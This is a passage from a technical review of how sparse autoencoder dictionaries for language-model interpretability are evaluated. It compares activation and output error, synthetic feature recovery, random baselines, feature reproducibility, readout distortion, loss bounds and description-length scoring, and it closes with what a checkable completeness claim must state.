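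A more accurate stand-in would use the whole sensitivity matrix F. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tests the quadratic formula on 303 removals of a single dictionary feature in Pythia-410M. The predicted KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for activation magnitude. Removing one feature is a simpler change than splicing in a whole reconstruction, but the result suggests that a loss based on F would rank small errors well.

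The difficulty is the size of F, which for GPT-2 small has about 590,000 entries per token, compared with 768 for one gradient. Researchers who compress language models face a similar problem and also start from the quadratic formula. *IO-SVD* (2026) applies it to errors in the model's output scores, and *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) applies it to rounding errors in the weights. The second paper keeps only the diagonal of the formula's matrix and often assumes that the diagonal is constant within each weight matrix. For a dictionary, keeping only the diagonal would give each entry of the activation its own weight but ignore how the entries interact. Assuming that the diagonal is constant across a layer would bring back the ordinary squared error.

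## Does a lower output error mean better features?

Researchers who train sparse dictionaries usually want features they can use to detect a concept, change one behaviour without disturbing others, or trace a computation. A lower output error doesn't reliably produce such features, as the mixed SAEBench scores of Karvonen's fine-tuned dictionaries suggest.

### Practical tests after fine-tuning

For these tests, Karvonen took SAEBench's own dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, and fine-tuned them on 15 million tokens. Four of the tests matter most here:

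- Sparse probing checks whether the strength of a single feature is enough to tell if a text has some property, such as positive sentiment.
- RAVEL checks whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, and leave others alone, such as the language people speak there.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) checks whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue.
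- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether removing the features for one concept damages the classifier for that concept and spares the others.

ReLU dictionaries improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR and TPP. TopK dictionaries changed less, improving on SCR and TPP but getting worse on RAVEL. Output error fell in both designs, but their scores moved in opposite directions on three of the four tests.

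Karvonen suggests that ReLU dictionaries had more room to improve because their reconstructions started out worse and the L1 penalty had made their feature strengths too low. This could explain the large gains on RAVEL and sparse probing, but not why the same fine-tuning made SCR worse.

Dictionaries trained fully end-to-end had about the same spliced loss as fine-tuned ones but scored notably lower on RAVEL, SCR, TPP and feature absorption, which measures whether other features take over part of a concept that should have its own feature. Karvonen suspects the cause is that neighbouring tokens in unshuffled text are similar. But the locally trained dictionaries in the same comparison were trained on the same unshuffled text, so this can't be the whole explanation unless KL training is more sensitive to it. In a separate fine-tuning test, using 16 times as many sequences per batch made only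 minor differences.

He also raises the possibility that end-to-end features are closer to the ones the model uses, and that SAEBench favours features that are easy for people to name. The benchmark can't rule this out, because nobody knows Gemma's true features. But end-to-end features also depend on the random seed, so it is hard to argue that any one set of them is the set the model uses.

### Experiments with known features

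Researchers can get around this problem by making the activations themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained dictionaries of four designs, each with 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, to match the number of directions and how many were used in each activation.

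In one version, every direction was active equally often, and TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs explained roughly 70 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, which keeps the largest strengths across a batch instead of on each token, found 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others only 7 to 9 percent.

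These percentages count rare and common directions equally, which makes the failure look larger than it is. The directions ranged in frequency from about 1 in 300,000 samples to 1 in 16, and the dictionaries recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. A dictionary that recovers the most common 9 percent covers about 59 percent of the occasions on which some direction is active, and one that recovers the most common 43 percent covers about 99 percent. However, these dictionaries are still likely to miss rare features.

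Another objection is that 71 percent is not a good score in this experiment, because the activations contain no noise and the true directions with the right strengths would reconstruct them exactly. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports much smaller errors for 200 dictionaries trained on synthetic data with 256 true features. The average reconstruction loss was close to zero in all ten settings, yet on average fewer than 4 percent of the true features had a match. But these dictionaries used about 10 to 28 times as many active features as the data contained. An accurate dictionary that was as sparse as the true features but had the wrong directions would be stronger evidence than either experiment provides.

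The activation error may still be useful for comparing designs. Korznikov and colleagues also tested theirs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. These are the results with 20 active features:

| Design | Explained variance | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 77.3% | 0.31 |

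The two columns rank the designs identically. With 100 active features, the rankings also agree, except for two designs that are nearly tied. So designs with better scores had better features, although a score of almost 80 percent still occurred with poor features. However, these experiments test only the activation error, because they have no later layers.

### Random baselines

Real models do have later layers, but no known features to check against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary dictionaries with ones whose training they had deliberately restricted:

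- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the rest of the dictionary learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps random weights for deciding which features respond to an activation, but learns their thresholds and directions.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

If a test measures whether training found meaningful features, the unrestricted dictionaries should do much better. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features:

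| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained dictionaries, but their headline figures use the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder comes closest to full training on sparse probing, the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on RAVEL, and neither does well on both. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained dictionaries did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

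RAVEL scores should also be compared with 0.5, not zero. The score averages how well an intervention changes the targeted fact and how well it preserves the others, so an intervention that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on sparse probing, but it still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained one. At that layer, the test hardly distinguishes a trained dictionary from a useless one. At layer 12 of Gemma, where there is a real difference, the frozen decoder scores only about a quarter as far above 0.5 as the fully trained dictionary.

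The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful baseline and the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting direction will almost never have a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given true feature, but training can still move the direction a long way towards one.

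They also tested stricter limits. Raising the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, but the sparse probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681. At 0.95, the learned part of each direction is at most about 0.31, so the small drops in these two scores are better evidence for their claim than the original comparison.

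Splicing gave a similar result. Dictionaries with a frozen encoder or a frozen decoder had only modestly worse loss and KL divergence than fully trained ones. The soft-frozen dictionaries did about as well as fully trained ReLU ones, and sometimes better. An output error as low as an ordinary ReLU dictionary's is therefore weak evidence that training found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of dictionaries themselves.

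### When L0 is wrong

If L0 is too low, a dictionary with the wrong features can have a lower error than one with the right features. Suppose every Latin phrase in the training text occurs in a legal document, although most legal text is in English. The model represents "legal" and "Latin" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the dictionary may use only one feature per token. On a Latin phrase, the activation is the sum of the two directions. A dictionary with the two true directions has to leave one of them out, so its squared error is 1.

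A dictionary with one direction for "legal" and another for "legal Latin" would reconstruct every activation exactly, so its activation error and output error would both be zero. But its second feature represents "legal" and "Latin" together, not "Latin" alone. Removing that feature would also remove the information that the text is legal, and on a Latin hymn the feature would wrongly add that information.

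In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found this kind of mixing in synthetic data. The data had 50 perpendicular directions with random correlations, and 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the learned features matched the true directions. With an L0 of 5, every feature became a mixture, and the mixtures had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary at the same L0 (4.88). With an L0 of 18, some features were also mixtures, but many were correct.

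Training can produce these mixtures even when it starts from the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this in a smaller experiment with two active directions on average and L0 set to 1.8. Training moved the features away from the correct directions, adding to each a positive amount of any feature that tended to occur with it and a negative amount of any that tended not to. In a language model, a feature for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

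Researchers don't know the true L0 of a real model, but they can look for signs that a dictionary's directions mix features. If a dictionary is correct, most of its directions should have a dot product near zero with any given activation, since most features are absent from it. Mixed directions have larger dot products because they contain pieces of many features. In the synthetic data, a score based on these dot products was lowest at the true L0.

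On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the score rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, roughly where sparse probing did best across more than 100 tasks. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. But at one layer of Gemma, the score was nearly flat over a long range, so it is more useful for ruling out L0 values that are too low than for finding the right one.

The output error can't be used to identify the right L0 either. It generally keeps falling as more features are allowed to be active, even after probing accuracy has started to drop. In these models, a lower error goes with better probing up to an L0 of about 200. Above that, the error can fall without probing getting better, especially in BatchTopK dictionaries.

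### Do the same features recur?

If two training runs reach the same error with different features, we can't tell from the error which set is right. To measure how often this happens, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. The runs differed only in their random starting weights.

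The threshold for recurrence was a cosine similarity of 0.7, the same as in Delisle and Tan. About 52.2 percent of features were stable, recurring in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and 9.8 percent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 percent. Longer training helped only up to a point, and the unstable share was still about 8 percent after training on ten billion tokens.

The unstable features had little effect on the output. Stable features were active more than twice as often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still changed the loss much less. These results are averages over random selections, so a few very important features could still fail to recur when a dictionary rebuilds a massive activation. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK dictionaries can have zero error in that case.

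Within each run, the unstable features were concentrated in part of the activation space, and the part found in one run closely fitted the unstable features in the others. The runs may therefore have produced different axes for the same region. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. The other 80 recurred almost every time, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many different pairs of axes describe a plane equally well.

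The shared region in GPT-2 has an effective rank of about 450 to 500, out of 768 dimensions, so agreement about the region is a much weaker result than agreement about individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that the shared region explains every unstable feature.

The design of the dictionary affects recurrence more than its reconstruction error does:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
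|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Among TopK dictionaries, those with lower error had features that recurred less often across runs. The ReLU dictionary had the highest error and by far the most stable features. This trade-off is avoidable, since JumpReLU explained as much variance as the least sparse TopK dictionary but had only a third the share of unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary.

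Recurrence doesn't prove that a feature is correct, because every run could make the same mistake. The mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe comes from correlations in the data, so different runs would probably learn similar mixtures. But checking for recurrence detects some failures that other tests miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, but a language model judge could still give the features high interpretability scores.

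How much text a dictionary needs also depends on whether the goal is a low error or reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. With the smaller amounts, reconstruction and several SAEBench scores were often close to those of the full version. Far fewer features matched. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a close counterpart in the full version was as follows:

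| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The criterion is stricter than that of Gerasimov and colleagues. Each feature gets at most one partner, and both its encoder weights and its decoder direction must have a similarity above 0.7 to the partner's. Weaker matches can be misleading. One match with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 paired a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code.

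Reconstruction looks similar partly because of the scale used to report it. For one ReLU dictionary, loss recovered was 0.993 with 5 million tokens and 0.995 with 500 million, but the smaller run's loss increase was roughly 40 percent larger. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how well two runs on 500 million tokens match, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from having less data. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that even two full runs would differ in many of their features.

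*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case. In short training runs, the reconstruction error appeared to have settled while the similarity between different runs' directions was still within 1.5 percent of the similarity between random dictionaries. Longer training made the directions more similar across runs.

### Is a low output error at least necessary?

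One can accept all these results and still reject any dictionary with a high output error. If splicing in the reconstructions changes the predictions a lot, the dictionary has lost or distorted something that the later layers use, even if its features look sensible. On this view, a low output error is necessary for a good dictionary but not sufficient. Karvonen adds that error nodes are often among the most important contributors to a model's answer.

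This argument is convincing when applied to everything a layer passes on, but much weaker when applied to individual features. A dictionary with only ten features would have a very high output error even if all ten were correct.

A high error can also come from an L0 that is too low rather than from wrong directions. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment, a researcher who compared dictionaries by their error at an L0 of 5 would have discarded the correct one, which reconstructs the activations exactly at an L0 of 11. They measured only squared error, but the example of legal Latin shows that mixtures can also have a lower output error. It therefore makes sense to test a dictionary with more active features before deciding that its directions are wrong.

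It is also unclear how much output error should rule out a dictionary. A limit strict enough to exclude Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen dictionaries would also exclude many fully trained ReLU dictionaries, even though the ReLU design produced the most reproducible features in GPT-2.

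## In which space should a completeness claim be measured?

A completeness claim states how much of a model, or of one of its layers, a dictionary accounts for. Researchers need to decide what the dictionary should account for before a limit on the output error makes sense. Someone who wants to know what a layer represents has reason to measure completeness differently from someone who wants to know how the model reaches its predictions.

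### Activation space

The case for activation space is that it covers everything present in the activations, whether or not the model uses it on the test text. Suppose a layer encodes an estimate of the writer's age while processing a business letter. The estimate hardly affects the next words of the letter, so a dictionary could omit it while barely changing the output. But the model might use the same information in another conversation, and a researcher studying what the model infers about its users needs a measure that detects the omission.

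Olah (2025) gives a related reason in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. If each feature has one clear meaning and the features add up to the activations, they validly describe what the activations contain. The model's computation may be hard to follow in terms of these features, but the description won't be misleading. A dictionary that imitates a computation, such as a transcoder, can be misleading because it may get the right answers by a different method from the model's.

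The main objection to measuring completeness in activation space is that squared error depends on the coordinates. In an MLP, multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by ten and dividing its output weights by ten leaves the model's function unchanged, but it makes the neuron's activation ten times as large and any squared error in it a hundred times as large. Suppose two neurons have variances of 100 and 1, and a dictionary leaves squared errors of 1 and 0.5. The explained variance is 1 − 1.5/101, or 98.5 percent. Scaling up the second neuron and its reconstruction by ten makes both variances 100 and the errors 1 and 50, so the explained variance falls to 1 − 51/200, or 74.5 percent, even though only the units have changed.

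Dividing by the variance corrects only for a change of scale that all entries share. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* reports explained variance to correct for such a change. Computing the unexplained share of variance for each neuron and averaging the shares gives 25.5 percent in either set of units, but it gives a neuron that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot. There is also less freedom to rescale entries individually in the residual stream, because normalisation combines them all.

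*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objects on different grounds. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe their statistics, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer reads only the one direction that holds the answer. If the activations vary equally along that direction and the nine orthogonal to it, a dictionary could miss the direction the next layer reads, reconstruct the other nine perfectly and still explain 90 percent of the variance.

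In another of the post's examples, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, while later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with one feature per object needs only one active feature at a time, while a dictionary of colours and shapes needs two. Both can reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training for sparsity favours the first. A researcher could still work out colour and shape by watching how later layers respond to the four features, but that already uses information from outside the layer, as the post recommends.

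These examples are strong evidence against using activation error to judge whether a dictionary has found the model's own features. They matter much less for a claim about what the activations contain, since the activations include the nine unused directions. Even that claim covers only the data on which the error was measured. Omitting a feature that activates only on German text adds nothing to the activation error on English text, and the features SAEs find depend heavily on the training data, according to the post.

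### Output space

Splicing avoids both problems. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the output error, and neither do errors in parts of the activation that later layers don't use. Braun and colleagues argue for this measure by defining a functionally important feature as one that is important for explaining the network's behaviour on its training distribution.

That definition also shows the measure's limits. A dictionary that loses the writer's age can score well on business letters but fail on conversations where age matters. The spliced model can also reach the same predictions through a different computation, as end-to-end dictionaries seem to do. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small Boolean model whose true computation is known.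 Cross-layer transcoders could match the model's behaviour while replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones.

Testing on a wider range of text reduces the dependence on data and could expose a different computation by finding an input where it gives a different answer, but it can't fully establish that the computation is the same. In a LessWrong discussion of this result, one commenter suggested trying inputs unlike the training data. The reply was that a faithful replacement should pass such a test, but an unfaithful one might pass too. For example, two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly in different ways. Someone who claims only that the reconstructions preserve the model's behaviour doesn't need to show that the computation is the same.

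### Later layers and interventions

If the claim is about the computation, it makes sense to compare the two models at several points. Olah's sorting example supports this, because two sorting programs whose memory matches after every step are probably running the same algorithm. A transcoder that has to predict each layer's true output can diverge much less from the original model's computation than a dictionary judged only on the final prediction.

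A transcoder can still reproduce a layer's output through a different mechanism. Olah trained transcoders to imitate a single layer that computes the absolute value of each entry of its input. The layer does this with two neurons per entry, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the transcoders normally learned the same solution. He then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical, with ones in the first three entries and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature specific to this input that produced the whole output at once. The original layer had no such mechanism, but the sparsity penalty favoured one active feature over three.

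A simplified version shows why ordinary tests miss this. Suppose the memorising feature outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) in each of the first three entries. On the repeated input, it and the original both give (1, 1, 1), so the activation error and the output error are both zero. If we intervene by lowering x₁ to 0.9, the original gives (0.9, 1, 1) but the memorising feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), a difference that testing only on the repeated input would not reveal.

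Olah's remedy is to penalise the squared difference between the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. On the repeated input, the layer's Jacobian is diagonal because each output depends only on its own input, while the memorising feature makes every output depend on all three. Multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors gives an estimate of the penalty with little compute. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, although some other features stayed slightly distorted.

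Olah calls these results preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If one feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian should have one large component for that feature and nine small ones that are side effects of superposition. To match the Jacobian perfectly, a transcoder would have to reproduce these side effects too. Training could also lower the Jacobian penalty by giving features large weights and very negative biases, so that their activations are too weak to add much to the sparsity penalty.

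A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the model relies on the edited direction. An earlier paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that editing activations along a direction can produce the expected change in behaviour by activating a parallel pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A stricter test, which Ameisen and colleagues used, is to apply the same edit to the original and spliced models and compare the effects layer by layer. The researcher still has to choose the edits, the layers and the weight of each, and squared errors at later layers depend on scale just as they do at the dictionary's own layer.

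### What can a linear readout recover?

Many researchers use activations to train probes, which are simple predictors of some property such as a text's sentiment. For them, a good reconstruction is one from which a new probe would give the same answers. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, turns this into a measure. Put n activations in the rows of a matrix X, and let y hold the property's value for each. Ridge regression finds the weights w that minimise

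‖Xw − y‖² / n + λ‖w‖²

where λ here penalises large weights. Its predictions are K_X y, with

K_X = X (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹ Xᵀ

The readout distortion for the property y is the squared difference between the predictions from the original activations and those from the reconstructions:

‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖²

Weighting all possible properties equally gives the sum of the squared entries of K_X − K_X̂.

Squared error and sparsity don't determine this distortion. For example, say two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ is 0.5. One dictionary reconstructs the first as (1.5, 0) and gets the second right, while another gets the first right and reconstructs the second as (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and one active feature per token. The first dictionary has a distortion of 0.037 for a property that only the first token has and 0 for a property that only the second has. These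 two values are swapped for the second dictionary.

Readout distortion also limits how much any one direction can count. Leaving out a direction whose squared values sum to s adds s to the squared error but only (s/(s + nλ))² to the distortion, which never exceeds 1. With nλ = 1, leaving out directions with sums of 100 and 9 adds 0.98 and 0.81 to the distortion. The directions rank in the same order under both measures, so without a sparsity constraint the best ones to keep are the same. Researchers can change the order by specifying that some properties matter more than others.

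Deshpande trained dictionaries with 16,384 features and about 32 active per token on the activations after block 8 of GPT-2 small. Adding the distortion to the training loss reduced the distortion by 10.6 to 11.4 percent across three pairs of runs and slightly reduced squared error. Most random properties did better, though 9 to 10 percent did noticeably worse. The KL divergence on ordinary text fell by 1 to 2.6 percent. But on a test where the model picks the right name to complete a sentence, accuracy after splicing was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary dictionaries.

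A new probe can adapt to the reconstructions, but the model's later layers are fixed. If a dictionary swapped the same two entries in every activation, retrained probes would perform just as well, while the later layers would use the wrong entries. Deshpande proves that readout distortion is zero whenever the same rotation or reflection is applied to every activation, and therefore keeps the squared error in the training loss. Readout distortion thus suits a claim about which information remains available to new probes, but it is poor evidence about what the model does with that information.

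### What can a bound guarantee?

All these scores are averages on a test sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a bound that holds for new text from the same source:

1. Run the dictionary on calibration text, and collect every feature that is among the k strongest on any input. These features form the pool.
2. On N separate sequences, splice in reconstructions that use only the pool, and measure the loss.
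3. On the same sequences, splice in reconstructions from the full dictionary, and average the absolute difference between the spliced and original losses. This is the loss gap.
4. Measure η, the share of inputs that need a feature outside the pool.

Then, with a chosen probability such as 95 percent,

original model's expected loss ≤ spliced loss + loss gap + Δη + sampling terms

The sampling terms shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Δ, the largest possible difference between two losses, has to be finite, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix every prediction with a uniform distribution, giving the two equal weight in their experiments. The theorem assumes that nobody changes the model or the dictionary after seeing the test data, that the calibration text is separate, and that the test sequences are independent draws from the distribution the claim is about. Each of their sequences was 32 tokens of English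 web text, so the guarantee doesn't extend to long documents or code.

At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 sequences, the bound is 6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 + 0.75 = 7.92 bits (the sum uses rounded terms). They count a bound as informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits here. This is a low standard:

| Layer | KL divergence (bits) | Same most likely token | Bound with unlimited data (bits) |
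|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 16 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

Layer 20 passes, although the spliced model's most likely token matches the original's only 36 percent of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also kept the 64 strongest features of each dictionary, regardless of the rule it was trained with, which may have made some reconstructions worse.

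Measuring the original model's loss directly is a better way to learn about it than using the bound, and gives a limit of 5.50 bits at layer 30, as they acknowledge. They want to find out whether the reconstruction keeps enough information to support a bound at all. For a completeness claim, the proof's bound on the loss gap itself is more useful. With the same data and 95 percent confidence, the gap at layer 30 is below about 1.15 bits. Because the gap averages absolute differences, lower loss on one sequence can't cancel higher loss on another.

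These guarantees come from sampling and treat the model as a black box. AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) describes how Gross and colleagues instead prove a minimum accuracy from the model's weights. They use the length of the proof to measure how far an explanation compresses the model. Checking every input gives a tight bound but a very long proof, while an explanation that captures real structure allows a shorter proof. The Alignment Research Center's post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this won't work for large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst case of every interaction between parts of the network, even incidental ones, and these allowances make the bound loose.

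### Both errors in bits

Information theory gives the two errors a common unit, the bit. The best code for tokens drawn from the original model's distribution P uses log₂(1/P(i)) bits for token i. A code based on the spliced model's distribution Q uses log₂(1/Q(i)) bits instead. On average, this adds D(P‖Q) bits per token, which is the KL divergence in bits. In the toy case with three tokens, the best code averages 1.157 bits per token and the spliced model's code averages 1.280, a difference of 0.123. A KL divergence of 0.1 nats is 0.1 / ln 2 = 0.144 bits per token, or 144 extra bits over a thousand tokens.

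Tokens are discrete, so this number involves no choice of precision. The activation residual, x − x̂, consists of real numbers, and an exact code for them would be infinitely long. If an entry follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, and the code rounds it to the nearest multiple of a small step q, it takes about

log₂(s/q) + 2.05 bits

Take 768 independent entries with a standard deviation of 10 in the activation and 1 in the residual, so that the dictionary explains 99 percent of the variance:

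| Rounding step | Bits per token for the activation | Bits per token for the residual | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,675 | 4,123 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 9,226 | 6,675 | 28% |

The same dictionary removes 38 percent of the bits at one precision and 28 percent at the other, not counting the bits needed to encode the features. It saves 2,551 bits at either precision, so a comparison between two dictionaries can still hold when the precision changes, but the share left unexplained depends on the precision.

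One way to choose the precision is by its effect on the output. Rounding with step q adds an error of variance q²/12, which in a direction with sensitivity λ produces a KL divergence of about λq²/24 nats. For the sensitivities used earlier, 0.8 and 0.005, allowing 0.001 nats in each direction gives steps of 0.17 and 2.2. The more sensitive direction therefore needs 3.7 more bits than the other, and a direction with no effect on the output needs no bits. This removes the arbitrary choice of precision, but the activation code then no longer measures everything the layer represents.

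### Scoring an explanation by its length

Neither error measures the size of the explanation. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) measures it by treating a dictionary as a way to send activations to someone else. The description length is the number of bits needed for the feature strengths and the decoder together. A researcher sets a tolerance for the error, trains several dictionaries within it, reduces the precision of the strengths as far as the tolerance allows, and picks the dictionary with the shortest description.

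The tolerance can apply to the squared error or to the spliced model's loss, so the method works in either space. It doesn't choose between them, and it never adds the error to the bill. For D features, of which L0 are active at B bits each, the strengths take at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits per token, where log₂ D is the cost of saying which feature is active. A GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, 65 of them active at 7 bits each, needs 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at 7 bits takes 5,376. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with one feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and give its cost as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives only about 2,006. They appear to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. Even so, the ordinary dictionary remains the shortest.

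As they note, the comparison favours the dictionary, because the dictionary explains only 93 percent of the variance. If the entries of the activation vector were independent Gaussians with equal variance, explaining 93 percent would shorten the code for each entry by 1.92 bits, or 1,473 bits per token. Encoding the features takes 1,405 bits per token, so a code that also had to send the residual would save almost nothing by using the dictionary. Real activations are far from this simple case, but the calculation shows how much the apparent compression depends on discarding the error.

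Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance for squared error. The shortest description used features that looked like pen strokes. Dictionaries with more active features learned small fragments, and sparser ones learned nearly whole digits. Minimizing description length can also prevent some of the merging that sparsity rewards. If two independent properties are each present half the time, separate features give an average L0 of 1 and take 2 bits. Three features for "only the first", "only the second" and "both" lower the average L0 to 0.75 but take 2.4 bits when each feature is coded separately.

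ARC's surprise accounting adds the two costs that Ayonrinde and colleagues keep apart:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the observed behaviour is given that explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, the 256 possible inputs give 256 bits of surprise. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit and raises the chance of TRUE to three quarters, which brings the total to about 107 bits. The full explanation, that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, takes 23 bits to specify and leaves no surprise.

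This example belongs to output space because the behaviour is an output, although the explanation refers to the inside of the circuit. For a dictionary, the second term could be the number of bits needed to code the original model's tokens with the spliced model, which is the best code's length plus the KL divergence. The first term would include the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, the decoder of the GPT-2 dictionary takes about 134 million bits. Doubling its size to save 0.01 bits per token would reduce the total number of bits only after about 13 billion tokens.

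This calculation also depends on where the feature strengths come from. Sending them separately would take 1,405 bits per token, thousands of times the 0.144 bits at stake in the output. The accounting works only if the model's earlier layers supply the activations and the encoder computes the strengths from them. A dictionary for one layer therefore explains that layer only given the output of the layers before it. ARC describes surprise accounting as a potential but still informal measure of quality.

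### What a checkable claim must state

Whichever space a researcher chooses, other people should be able to repeat the measurement. An invented example of a checkable claim is: "We replaced the residual stream before layers 5, 10 and 15 in a single run, at every position including the first, with 60 of 32,000 features active per layer. On a million tokens of unseen web text, in sequences of 1,024, the mean D(P‖Q) was 0.4 nats, compared with 9 nats when we set the same activations to zero."

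A completeness claim has to name the layers because the results differ so much between them. In Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's experiment, the KL divergence was more than ten times as high at layer 4 as at layer 30. The claim must also describe the kind of text used and its length, and if it is about computation, the interventions. The token positions matter most in activation space, where one dominant direction can hide a large error, as it did in the dictionary for which Delisle and Tan found 99.96 percent of the variance explained. A claim in activation space should also specify how the activations were scaled.

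A completeness claim has to report sparsity as both the number of active features and the size of the dictionary, since increasing either usually lowers the error without making the explanation simpler. If the claim gives a percentage, it also needs to give the reference point and the raw values on both sides, so that readers can recalculate the percentage against a baseline they find more sensible.

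Finally, researchers who make a completeness claim must state whether the dictionaries replaced their layers jointly or one at a time. If jointly, the researchers should also state whether each dictionary received the original activations or those produced by the earlier reconstructions.
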